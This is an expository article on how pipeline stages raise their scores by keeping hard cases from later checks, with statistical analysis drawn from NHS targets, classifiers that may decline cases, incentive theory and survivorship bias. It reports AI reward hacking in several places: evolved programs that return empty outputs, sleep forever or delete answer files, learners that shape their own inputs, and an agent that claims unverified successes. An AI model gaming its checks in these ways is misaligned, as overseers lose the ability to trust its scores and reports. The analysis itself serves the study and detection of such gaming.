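# How pipeline stages raise their own scores by keeping cases from later checks

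## What it means for a pipeline stage to keep cases from later checks

Many institutions and computer systems handle their work in stages. A triage nurse sees a patient before the doctor does, a recruiter reads an application before the interview panel meets, and a small, cheap AI model sorts records before a larger one processes those the first could not classify. A *pipeline* is a process in which cases pass through several stages in order. A *case* is one item moving through it, such as a patient, a post, a loan application, or a software task. An *upstream stage* is an earlier step that decides which cases move on, and a *downstream check* is a later step that examines the cases that reach it.

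A stage usually has a *score*, the figure others use to judge, pay, train or select it. Often the score covers only the cases that reached a later check, because only those have a recorded result. The stage can then raise its score either by doing better work or by keeping likely failures away from the check.

Since the early 2000s, hospitals in England have had a target to admit, transfer or discharge accident and emergency (A&E) patients within four hours of arrival. If the clock starts when a patient comes through the door, a full department can improve its four-hour figure by leaving new patients in the ambulances outside until staff are sure of finishing with them in time. The patients wait at least as long as before, and the ambulances cannot answer other calls. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, lists this among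 the practices that inspectors reported.

The real clock was stricter than the imagined one, because a patient still in the ambulance after 15 minutes counted as having arrived. A health minister told Parliament this in December 2002 (Hansard, 2002), and NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019) contain the same rule. The queue can therefore hide at most 15 minutes of each patient's wait, provided someone records when the ambulance arrived. The score is still in use. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* (September 2026) gives the target as 95% of patients within four hours, which hospitals have not met since 2013-14.

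### What reaches the check

*Fair Pipelines* (2017) models each stage as a decision function that returns a 0 or a 1 for each case. In a "filtering pipeline," only the cases with a 1 go on to the next stage. In the paper's hiring example, the first decision covers the whole pool of applicants and the second covers only those who passed the first. An employer who studies only the second decision learns nothing about the applicants rejected at the first.

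*Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016) works out how adding filters to a chain affects two standard measures. Recall, the share of the wanted items that the chain finds, can never rise, because a later filter cannot bring back a wanted item that an earlier one discarded. Precision, the share of the items let through that are wanted, may rise or fall depending on the data. A chain can therefore become more precise with each stage while losing more of the wanted items.

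The *denominator* of a rate is the set of cases over which it is calculated. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that a stage passes on or decides, and whose results therefore enter the measurement. Low coverage is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. *CascadeFilter* (2026) describes a three-stage AI system for filtering records cheaply. In three groups of tests, the first stage settled on average 69%, 38% and 59% of the records by itself, and the final stage received between 2.5% and 31.2% of them, depending on the question. The system is designed to divide the work this way, but someone who saw only the final stage's accuracy would know about less than a third of the records, even on the question for which that stage received the most.

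### Five forms of diversion

*Diversion* is any act that keeps a case from a later check. It takes five forms, and Bevan and Hood give a hospital example of each.

- A stage can hold a case back before the count begins, as with the patients in the queue of ambulances.
- It can delay a case. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, for which there was no target.
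- It can relabel a case so that a different rule applies. Under a 12-hour limit on waits for a hospital bed, trolleys became "beds" once staff had put them in a hallway.
- It can drop a case from the records. Auditors found that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run local hospitals, had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.
- It can send a case elsewhere. Surgeons whose death rates are public may turn away high-risk patients, though the evidence for this was anecdotal.

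Delay can be hard to spot because it may consist only of making an ordinary decision late. England has a second clock for emergency patients who need a bed. Under NHS England's rules, it starts when a clinician decides to admit the patient or when treatment in A&E ends, whichever is later, so a late decision keeps a long wait out of the count. NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 71,517 patients waited at least 12 hours from the decision to admit, while 192,168 spent more than 12 hours in a major or specialist department, counting from arrival. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the emergency doctors' professional body, had already called the first measure "misleading" in a consultation response (RCEM, 2021). The gap does not prove that anyone postponed decisions to look better, since doctors need test results before they decide and some of the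 people in the larger figure never needed a bed. But the narrower measure leaves out much of the waiting, and a hospital could add to that waiting without worsening its score.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an upstream stage receives 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 are easy and 1% of them fail; the other 100 are hard and 30% of them fail. If the stage passes everything on, the check finds 9 failures among the easy cases and 30 among the hard ones, for a total of 39 in 1,000, or a score of 3.9%.

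If the stage diverts 80 of the hard cases, the check receives the 900 easy cases, with their 9 failures, and 20 hard cases, with 6. The score is now 15 failures out of 920, or 1.6%. The failure rate has fallen by more than half, though the stage has not handled any case better. Coverage has also fallen from 100% to 92%, but a summary that gives only the failure rate would not show this.

Diverting cases lowers a stage's failure rate only when those cases fail more often than the average case. Diverting 80 cases at random would leave the expected failure rate at 3.9%. The stage therefore needs some ability to tell hard cases from easy ones, as a triage nurse or a trained filter does.

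As for the 80 cases themselves, the score is the same whatever becomes of them.

| What the stage does, and what follows | Failures among the 80 | True failures in all 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts nobody | 24 | 39 | 3.9% |
| Diverts 80, who fail as often as before | 24 | 39 | 1.6% |
| Diverts 80, and half fail for want of attention | 40 | 55 | 1.6% |
| Diverts 80 to a service that suits them better, and 10% fail | 8 | 23 | 1.6% |

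In the third row, true failures rise from 39 to 55 while the score improves. The figure of one half is invented, but this kind of harm does occur. Bevan and Hood cite a count of 25 patients who lost their vision over two years because the hospital postponed their eye follow-ups, and they think the real number was probably higher.

Several fields have their own names for this problem. Judging the stage by the 920 cases is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remained to be observed. Machine-learning researchers speak of *selective labels* when outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lent them money. In medicine, *verification bias* is the error in a test's measured accuracy that arises because doctors mostly check its positive results. *Cream-skimming* is the practice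 of accepting easy cases and avoiding hard ones in order to look better, so the term describes conduct rather than a statistical error.

### Honest triage and tampering

The last row of the table is honest triage, where a stage sends cases elsewhere because that is better for them and still counts their outcomes. The counting matters as much as the motive because outsiders can inspect the count but can rarely tell what the motive was.

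NHS England's rules show such counting in practice. When staff in a main A&E department send a patient to a family-doctor service or a minor-injuries unit on the same site, the visit counts once and the clock runs from arrival at the first department, so moving the patient gains no time. If the patient then gets worse and comes back, the main department is responsible for the visit and for any breach of the four-hour limit. Under the same rules, however, a patient whom staff send straight to same-day emergency care on arrival does not count as an A&E attendance. That may well be the best route for the patient, but the four-hour figure cannot show whether it is, because the patient is not in its denominator.

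Tampering alters the check itself, as when someone falsifies the reading or disables the instrument after the case arrives. Bevan and Hood report that in a third of English ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Diversion leaves the check working properly. An auditor who rechecked all 920 results in the example would find them all correct, and would discover the diversion only by asking about the missing 80. The distinction can blur with records, where removing a case from the list is dropping but keeping it there with a false result is tampering.

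Diversion and tampering can both be *gaming*, which means raising a score in a way that fails to serve the score's purpose or harms it. Such gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Diversion is one way this happens, because the failure rate among checked cases stops being a fair guide to quality once someone gains by choosing which cases get checked.

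### Diversion that nobody planned

Gaming can happen without anyone planning it. In England, junior staff wrongly adjusted some waiting lists because they followed established but incorrect procedures. A manager can also cause diversion without asking for it. If she promotes whichever team has the best figures and tells the others to copy its methods, a team that happens to shed its hard cases will do well, and its habits will spread.

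Selection by computer works the same way, with even less room for intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers who breed programs by keeping the variants that score best and changing them at random. One such system, GenProg, repairs faulty software and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, along with tests of whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order, though the program had dropped every case it might have got wrong. When another project capped the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. This is similar to keeping patients waiting where their waiting time isn't counted.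 In a further experiment, selection that was equally without intent produced a program that tampered with its test by deleting the files that held the correct answers, after which it received full marks.

These programs faced a fixed test. A closer parallel to a pipeline is a system whose output affects which cases it gets next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied such systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its score can rise because it predicts better or because the users who are hard to predict leave.

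The first experiment was a simple test in which a learner must guess two random numbers. Each averages zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can therefore accept a slightly worse score now to get easier cases later. Ordinary training, which corrects each guess against its own error, almost never led to this. The next version added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, learners now often guessed above 0.5 for the second number. Copying the best scorers was enough to produce this behavior, even though the scoring rule was the same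 and nobody had told the system to look further ahead.

In a simulated news service with 20 learners, the outer loop made predictions more accurate sooner and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. In this simplified simulation, recommendations drive some users away by design, whatever the training method, but selecting on the score sped up the change. A company that shows two versions of a product to different users and keeps the one with the better figures is also running an outer loop. If one version drives away the customers it serves worst, and the company measures satisfaction among those who stay, the test will favour that version, and the company may never learn why.

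Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up the behaviour however long it trained, and *revealed* if it would, given enough capacity and experience. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, because it is too weak or the behaviour is too hard to learn. In the news simulation, the outer loop increased drift only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it among weaker ones. A stage that has not diverted cases may therefore have no incentive to do so, or it may not yet be good enough at telling which cases to divert.

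## Theory: when holding cases back raises a score

Four quantities determine whether diversion raises a score and whether it does harm. Let *r* be the failure rate of the whole pool if the stage diverted no cases, and let *d* be the share of cases it diverts. Let *q* be the rate at which the diverted cases would have failed had they stayed, and *s* the rate at which they fail wherever they end up.

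A pool of N cases starts with *r*N failures, and *dq*N of them leave with the diverted cases. The check now finds (*r* − *dq*)N failures among (1 − *d*)N cases, so the measured failure rate is

(*r* − *dq*) / (1 − *d*)

This measured rate is lower than *r* by *d*(*q* − *r*)/(1 − *d*), so the score improves only when *q* is greater than *r*. The true rate over all N cases changes by *d*(*s* − *q*). The measured rate does not depend on *s*, so the score can improve while the true rate gets worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, *r* was 3.9%, *d* was 8% and *q* was 30%, so the score is 1.6% for any value of *s*.

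The score can also worsen when nobody is worse off. Suppose the same stage sends 500 of its 900 easy cases to a cheaper service that handles them equally well. The check now finds 34 failures in 500 cases, and the score rises from 3.9% to 6.8%. A stage scored this way has a reason to keep easy cases as well as to get rid of hard ones.

The better a stage can identify cases that would fail, the fewer it must divert to reach a target failure rate. If *r* is the current failure rate, *t* the target, and *q* the failure rate that the cases it diverts would have had, the stage must divert a share (*r* − *t*)/(*q* − *t*) of all cases. To get from 3.9% to 2%, it must divert 6.8% of cases if 30% of those it picks would have failed. If only 10% would have failed, it must divert 24%, which somebody may notice.

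Diverting a hard case can also improve the score more than treating it better. Suppose a new treatment halves one patient's risk, from 30% to 15%. Among 1,000 patients, this improves the score by 0.015 percentage points, while sending the same patient away improves it by 0.026. Better treatment helps the score as much as diversion only if it brings the case's risk down to about the pool's average, which requires a large reduction for a hard case.

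### The price of a diverted case

Computer scientists have studied the same choice in classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category, when the program may decline to answer. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes it using a penalty for wrong answers and a fixed penalty for declining. The classifier declines a case when the expected penalty for answering is larger than the penalty for declining.

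*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyzes the version with two categories, where a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. If the penalty for declining is above 0.5, it never declines, because the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time. If the penalty is zero, it declines every case it has any doubt about.

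The same holds for the 1,000 cases. Answering all of them gives a loss of 39, one for each failure. Declining the 100 hard ones gives a loss of 9 plus 100 times the penalty for declining a case, and declining everything gives 1,000 times that penalty. The best policy is therefore to decline nothing when the penalty is above 30%, only the hard cases when it is between 1% and 30%, and everything when it is below 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that a classifier can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input.

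Few hospitals or companies state how much a diverted case should count as a failure, but every scoring rule implies some value. If each diverted case adds *c* to the count of failures, the score over the whole pool is *r* − *dq* + *dc*. The table applies this formula to the stage that diverts 80 hard cases and would have scored 3.9% without diverting any.

| Treatment of the 80 diverted cases | Implied price *c* | Score |
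|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 0 | 1.5% |
| Leave them out | The score itself | 1.6% |
| Count their real outcomes, if half of them fail | 50% | 5.5% |
| Count them as failures | 100% | 9.5% |

Leaving diverted cases out of the score gives the same figure as assuming that they fail exactly as often as the cases that stayed. A stage therefore improves its score by diverting any case whose risk exceeds its current failure rate, and that rate falls as it diverts more of them. The threshold starts at 3.9%, so diverting the first hard case helps. Once all 100 hard cases have gone, the threshold is 1%, and diverting any easy case that the stage can recognise as slightly riskier than that also helps. The process stops only when the stage can no longer tell which remaining cases are riskier than average.

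Holding cases back raises a score even more when unchecked cases count as successes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an AI agent that earns a bonus for each success it claims. The agent's claim has to match the outcome if somebody verifies it, but if nobody does, any positive bonus makes claiming success optimal. Keeping a case from verification then turns a possible failure into a certain recorded success, so diverting any case that might fail raises the expected score, even if the case is easy.

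If the aim is fewer failures overall, the penalty for diverting a case should be *s*, the failure rate at the place where diverted cases go. Under Chow's rule, a case is then diverted when *q* is greater than *s*, which is exactly the condition for the true rate to fall. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a study of AI fact-checkers, makes the general point that once somebody else decides the declined cases, the two decision makers should be judged on their combined results. A fixed penalty is right only if the second decision maker's loss is the same for every case. Often nobody knows *s*. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a sentencing aid that withholds its advice when uncertain and leaves the judge to decide alone. Whether that helps or harms the defendant depends on how good the judge's unaided judgment is. Gaps in the training data can also make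 the aid abstain more often for women and for people from racialised communities, so the burden may fall unevenly.

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. The errors can also be deliberate. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's owner can make it decline chosen cases while it stays accurate, though comparing its stated confidence with its real accuracy can expose this.

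### Reporting risk together with coverage

People who cannot agree on how heavily to penalise declined cases can instead set a limit on the error rate or on coverage. Franc and colleagues compare Chow's approach with two that set such limits. One fixes the highest acceptable error rate among answered cases and maximises coverage, while the other fixes the lowest acceptable coverage and minimises the error rate. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of policy, which declines cases whose expected error is above some threshold. They also observe that the classifier's predictions on declined cases can be arbitrary, because those predictions do not count towards the error rate.

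The *risk-coverage curve* shows every such threshold. To draw it, an evaluator ranks the cases from most to least confident, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate among the accepted cases against the share accepted. For the 1,000 cases, a stage that can tell hard from easy has an error rate of 3.9% at full coverage, 2.5% at 95%, 1.6% at 92% and 1.0% at 90%. Below 90% coverage the curve is flat, because the stage cannot tell one easy case from another. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses random rejection as its baseline, which gives a flat line at the overall error rate. The gap between that line and the curve measures how well a stage sorts the cases.

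An honest report on a system that may decline cases plots its error rate against its coverage, the share of cases it answers. An error rate of 1.6% looks good by itself, but the curve shows that it is one chosen point and that the rate reaches 3.9% at full coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image classifiers, reports the error rate at fixed coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so that no system can gain by answering fewer cases than its rivals. It also reports the average error rate along the whole curve.

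Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives too much weight to errors the model made with high confidence. Such an error counts in almost every error rate on the curve, including those computed over only a few cases. They propose *generalized risk*, which divides the number of errors among accepted cases by the number of all cases, accepted or not. Averaging it over every threshold changed the ranking of methods on five of the six data sets they tried.

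Generalized risk at a single threshold does not correct for diversion. It includes the diverted cases in the denominator but leaves out their failures, which gives *r* − *dq*, the first row of the table, where a diverted case counts as a success. Traub and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all thresholds, so that a system gains nothing by picking a convenient one. A hospital or a content filter usually operates at a single threshold, so its score has to include the diverted cases along with their outcomes.

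Plotting the curve also requires those outcomes. An evaluator using a test set with an answer key knows how the declined cases would have turned out, but in ordinary operation often nobody knows.

### Paying for part of the work

Economists have studied this problem as a question about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort among several tasks for a principal, such as an employer, who can measure only some of them. The agent receives a fixed wage plus a bonus rate on measured performance, and chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus the personal cost of the work. The principal sets the bonus rate anticipating that choice. A higher rate also makes pay depend more on luck in the measurement, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk.

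One of their examples is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful and gives good advice, and the job is worthless without some care. The burden of the work depends only on the builder's total effort, and he will willingly do a certain amount without a bonus. If the owner pays any bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on care loses the builder money, so he puts all his effort into speed. Under a fixed wage, he does not mind how he divides the hours he is willing to work, so he can follow the owner's wishes. The owner therefore does best to pay no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

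This result is so stark because the two tasks are perfect substitutes. In the more general case of a teacher whose pupils sit tests in basic skills but not in higher-order thinking, the best bonus rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs and gives the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The ratio is positive when the tasks compete for attention, so the bonus should be smaller, and negative when doing one makes the other easier, so the bonus should be larger.

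Holmstrom and Milgrom do not discuss agents who choose their own cases, but their model extends easily to them. A stage that controls its intake has two jobs, handling the cases that go on to the check and finding a suitable place for the rest. If only the cases that go on affect its pay, the model predicts that a stronger bonus will draw attention away from the others. The stage can also change the measure itself with little effort by choosing its intake. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an agent who can waste resources on manipulating the measure, and conclude that the best bonus balances that waste against the extra genuine work that the bonus encourages.

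The model also includes remedies that don't change pay. An employer can forbid competing activities, and should forbid more of them where performance is hard to measure and bonuses are weak. On this reasoning, a stage should have little freedom over routing if nobody can follow up the cases it sends away. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second. In a pipeline, the routing would go to somebody whose pay does not depend on the score. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a pieceworker may always be able to work faster by taking less care, and a surgeon's decision not to operate is hard to separate from surgery.

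They find some support for the theory in studies of the electronics industry, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or relied on independent representatives. This fits the link between measurement and job design, but it does not test what happens when agents pick their cases.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the model to AI agents. Reward hacking usually means that an AI system raises its score in ways its designers did not intend. The paper argues that AI is distinctive because the structure of its performance measure is so transparent. If so, a designer may be able to list before training which outcomes carry no reward, which a hospital manager can seldom do.

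### Learners that change their own inputs

The builder understands his contract, but a learning program can end up doing the same thing without understanding the scheme. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, selection on accuracy sped up the loss of some types of user. They also built a smaller test that isolates the trade-off between scoring well now and making later rounds easier. In it, a program repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Choosing to "cooperate" rather than "defect" lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Always defecting averages minus half a point per round, while always cooperating averages zero.

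The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it gives up reward now to improve its situation in the next round, much as a stage might spend effort today getting rid of tomorrow's difficult cases.

Whether the program learned to cooperate or defect depended on the training method. Simple trial and error, which makes a choice more likely after it earns a reward, almost always led to defection. Adding population-based training, the outer loop that copies the best scorers over the worst, often led to cooperation when the population was large, and more frequent copying made cooperation more likely. Replacing the copying with an outer loop that adjusted the program to raise its total reward also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

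Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice, produced cooperation without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This happened because it mostly repeated its last choice. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the round before too and was receiving the benefit, so its estimates credited the current choice with a reward that came from the previous one. Krueger and colleagues think something similar explains why population-based training produced cooperation even when the copying took place after every round.

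So a program designed to ignore the future can still learn to improve its own inputs. A method that credits any habits that occur alongside good scores may be enough to cause this. These results come from tiny artificial worlds, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

The researchers also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner inherits each improved situation. In most versions of the test, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with simple training, but cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

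### When a better part makes the whole worse

Improving one stage can also make a pipeline worse even when no stage holds cases back. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a *self-defeating improvement*. Engineers replace an upstream model with one that does better on its own test, and at least one downstream model then does worse, even after they retrain it on the new model's output.

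To find the cause, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible model, into three parts:

- *Upstream error* is the loss that remains even if the downstream model makes the best possible use of what it receives. It can grow when the upstream test rewards the wrong things.
- *Downstream approximation error* arises when the best use of the input is too complex for the type of model downstream, as when a model that can only draw straight lines needs a curve.
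- *Downstream estimation error* arises when the right model is available but the training data are too few to find it.

A self-defeating improvement means that at least one of these has grown. When two upstream models feed a third, another possibility is that their mistakes had been cancelling each other out, so correcting one model exposed the other's mistakes.

The experiment used a vision system like one a self-driving car might have. An upstream model compares images from two cameras to estimate disparity, the shift in an object's position between them, which the system uses to calculate distance. Separate models then detect cars and pedestrians. Training the upstream model directly on disparity reduced its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. With one type of detector, however, average precision (higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 for pedestrians. With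 a second type, it fell from 33.64 to 32.78 for cars and hardly changed for pedestrians.

The new upstream model was better at close range and worse far away. Most cars in the data were far away, but the upstream test had rewarded accuracy at close range. The fall in the pedestrian score is harder to explain, because that test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues traced the fall to the detector's training data, which also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

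The test set was the same for all the models before and after the change. The upstream model could alter what the detectors received about each scene but could not remove a scene, so *d* in the formula was zero throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a better component can harm the whole system without diversion. When a stage's score rises and later results get worse, an investigator has to find out whether the set of cases changed before inferring diversion.

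### The conditions for diversion to pay

Let *w* be what the stage gains for each point of improvement in its score, and *k* what the diverting costs it in effort or risk of discovery. When the score leaves diverted cases out, diversion pays if

*w* × *d*(*q* − *r*)/(1 − *d*) > *k*

The stage needs control over routing, or *d* is zero. The control can be indirect. For example, a recommender that cannot remove users can still show them boring content that leads them to leave. The stage also needs some ability to sort cases, or *q* will be no higher than *r*.

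The score must also omit some or all of the diverted cases' outcomes. If it includes all their outcomes, the gain becomes *w* × *d*(*q* − *s*), and the stage raises its score only by sending cases where they fail less often. A hospital that counts deaths among the patients it transfers, but only those within a week, still raises its score by transferring patients who are likely to die in the second week.

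Finally, the score must influence what the stage does, through pay, promotion, training or selection. Without this feedback, *w* is zero, as it is for the builder on a fixed wage. Krueger and colleagues' simplest learners almost never made their later inputs easier until an outer loop began selecting on the score.

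## Statistics: what the figures hide when diverted cases have no recorded outcome

Analysts of wartime bombing, mutual funds, medical tests, bail and bank loans have all had to judge a whole group when some of its cases had no recorded outcome. How much they could learn about the group depended on what they knew about how those cases went missing.

### Planes that did not return

In a famous story about survivorship bias, American officers in 1943 wanted to armour their bombers on the fuselage, where the returning planes had the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines had not come back to be counted.

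In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared the story of Wald and the returning planes with the record and found "very little evidence for the best bits." Wald's surviving work on the subject consists of eight technical memoranda, none of which describes a meeting between him and a room of officers. Casselman later added a postscript quoting W. Allen Wallis, Wald's colleague in a wartime research group at Columbia University. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald worked out how to estimate which parts were actually vulnerable. The core of the story therefore rests on Wallis's recollection, published decades later.

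Casselman also writes that Wald did not tell the military what to do. This is nearly right, but Wald did remark in the last memorandum that its results could guide where to place armour.

The memoranda, published as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, address a harder problem than the one in the story. Commanders knew how many planes had gone into combat, how many had returned, and how many hits each of those had taken. Wald wanted to know how many hits the missing planes had taken.

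Let *v* be the chance that a plane survives any one hit. A plane that takes two hits returns with probability *v*², so if 29 planes return with two hits, about 29/*v*² must have taken two. Doing this for every number of hits and adding up the results must give the total number of planes hit. That total is no mystery, because every plane that took no hits came home. If N planes fought and A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, then

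A₁/*v* + A₂/*v*² + A₃/*v*³ + … = N − A₀

and the only unknown is *v*. In one of Wald's invented examples, 400 planes fight and 359 return, of which 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. The equation puts *v* at about 0.85. For 68 planes to return with one hit, about 80 must have taken one, so about 12 of the 41 lost planes went down after a single hit.

This version assumes that enemy fire caused every loss and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane. Wald drops the second assumption in other memoranda, and then usually gets a range instead of a single number.

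In the same example, Wald assumes that hits are spread over the plane in proportion to surface area. He then compares each part's expected share of the hits with its share of the holes on returning planes.

| Part | Share of area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
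| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The fuel system had the fewest holes because it is small, but its vulnerability was only average. The engines stand out because they had fewer holes than their size would predict.

An analyst can't tell from the holes in returning planes alone where a plane is most vulnerable. Wald imagines a plane with two areas, where all the hits on returning planes are in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the returning planes would look the same either way. To choose between the two explanations, an analyst needs outside knowledge of where hits fall, which Wald suggested getting from the spread of the guns' fire or from tests with dummy bullets. Similarly, an auditor who finds hardly any hard cases at a downstream check needs a record of what entered the pipeline to tell whether few hard cases arrived or an upstream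 stage diverted them.

### Funds that closed

Investment companies tend to close mutual funds that do badly or merge them into other funds. A database that lists only the funds now on sale leaves out those bad records, so its average return is too high.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured the effect by tracking all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. Carhart (1997), in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports that they estimated the overstatement at between zero and two percentage points a year, depending on the model used to judge performance. The other estimates Carhart lists range from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

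Part of this spread comes from the length of the period studied. The published version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and their returns had trailed the survivors' by about 4% a year. Leaving them out inflated the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and by about 1 percentage point in samples longer than 15 years.

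The bias grows with the length of the sample because companies usually close a fund after several bad years, not one. A short sample still includes funds that are in the middle of a bad run. Over 15 years, the funds that did badly early on have had time to close, and their early returns are missing from the sample. Carhart and colleagues prove that the bias would be the same for any length of sample if companies closed funds on a single year's result. Even their own database probably understates the problem, since they found no returns for 53 of the vanished funds.

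*Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the investment firm Dimensional, shows that the bias persists in data on actively managed American share funds from 1991 to 2020. The median *alpha*, the annual return beyond what a standard model predicts for the risks taken, was −0.84% among surviving funds and −1.44% among all funds. Leaving out the funds that did not survive therefore hid more than a third of the shortfall.

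Missing funds can distort more than the average. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, asked whether survivorship could make past success seem to predict future success. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated their simulation with 600 imaginary funds. None had any skill, but some took more risk than others. Each year the worst 10% dropped out, leaving 393 after four years. Among these, the better half in one year tended to do better again the next. Risky funds that lost had dropped out, so a high return was often a sign of a risky fund, and the risky funds that remained had high returns in other years too.

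When Hendricks and colleagues sorted the same simulated survivors into eight groups, the worst performers in one year did better the next year than the groups just above them, because the bottom group was also full of risky funds. In real data, later performance rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best. They concluded that mutual fund performance does persist over short periods. This kind of check is useful because it tests for a pattern that selection leaves in the surviving cases, so it needs no data on the missing ones.

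The effect of missing cases, however, depends on how they drop out. In the real funds that Carhart and colleagues studied, leaving out those that had disappeared made persistence in performance look weaker, because funds that lose repeatedly are the ones that close. In a draft, Carhart also found that the biases could reverse the apparent link between a fund's performance and its fees or size. An expensive fund that survives has often done well enough to cover its costs, so looking only at survivors understates the harm from fees.

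Restoring the dead funds to the data still leaves a bias. Some closed after a run of bad luck that had no time to even out, so their records make them look less skilled than they were. The economist Juhani Linnainmaa calls this *reverse survivorship bias*, and a CFA Institute summary (2013) gives his estimates as 0.43 to 0.62 points a year. If a pipeline stops accepting cases from a source after a few early failures, that source's record will be biased in the same way.

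### Tests that doctors check mainly when positive

With funds and planes, the failures vanish. Verification bias arises because doctors seldom check a test's negative results, and it can be large.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them are ill. The test has a *sensitivity* of 70%, meaning it is positive for 70 of the 100 ill people, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it is negative for 810 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors then do a definitive examination on all 160 people with positive results, but on only 10% of the 840 with negative results.

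| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all examined | 70 | 90 |
| Negative, the 84 examined | 3 | 81 |
| Negative, after counting each examined person ten times | 30 | 810 |

An evaluator who counts only the people examined finds 73 who are ill, 70 of whom tested positive, and reports a sensitivity of 96%. Of the 171 healthy people examined, 81 tested negative, so the measured specificity is 47%. These figures greatly overstate the test's ability to detect illness and greatly understate its ability to clear healthy people. If doctors examined nobody with a negative result, measured sensitivity would be 100% no matter how many ill people the test missed.

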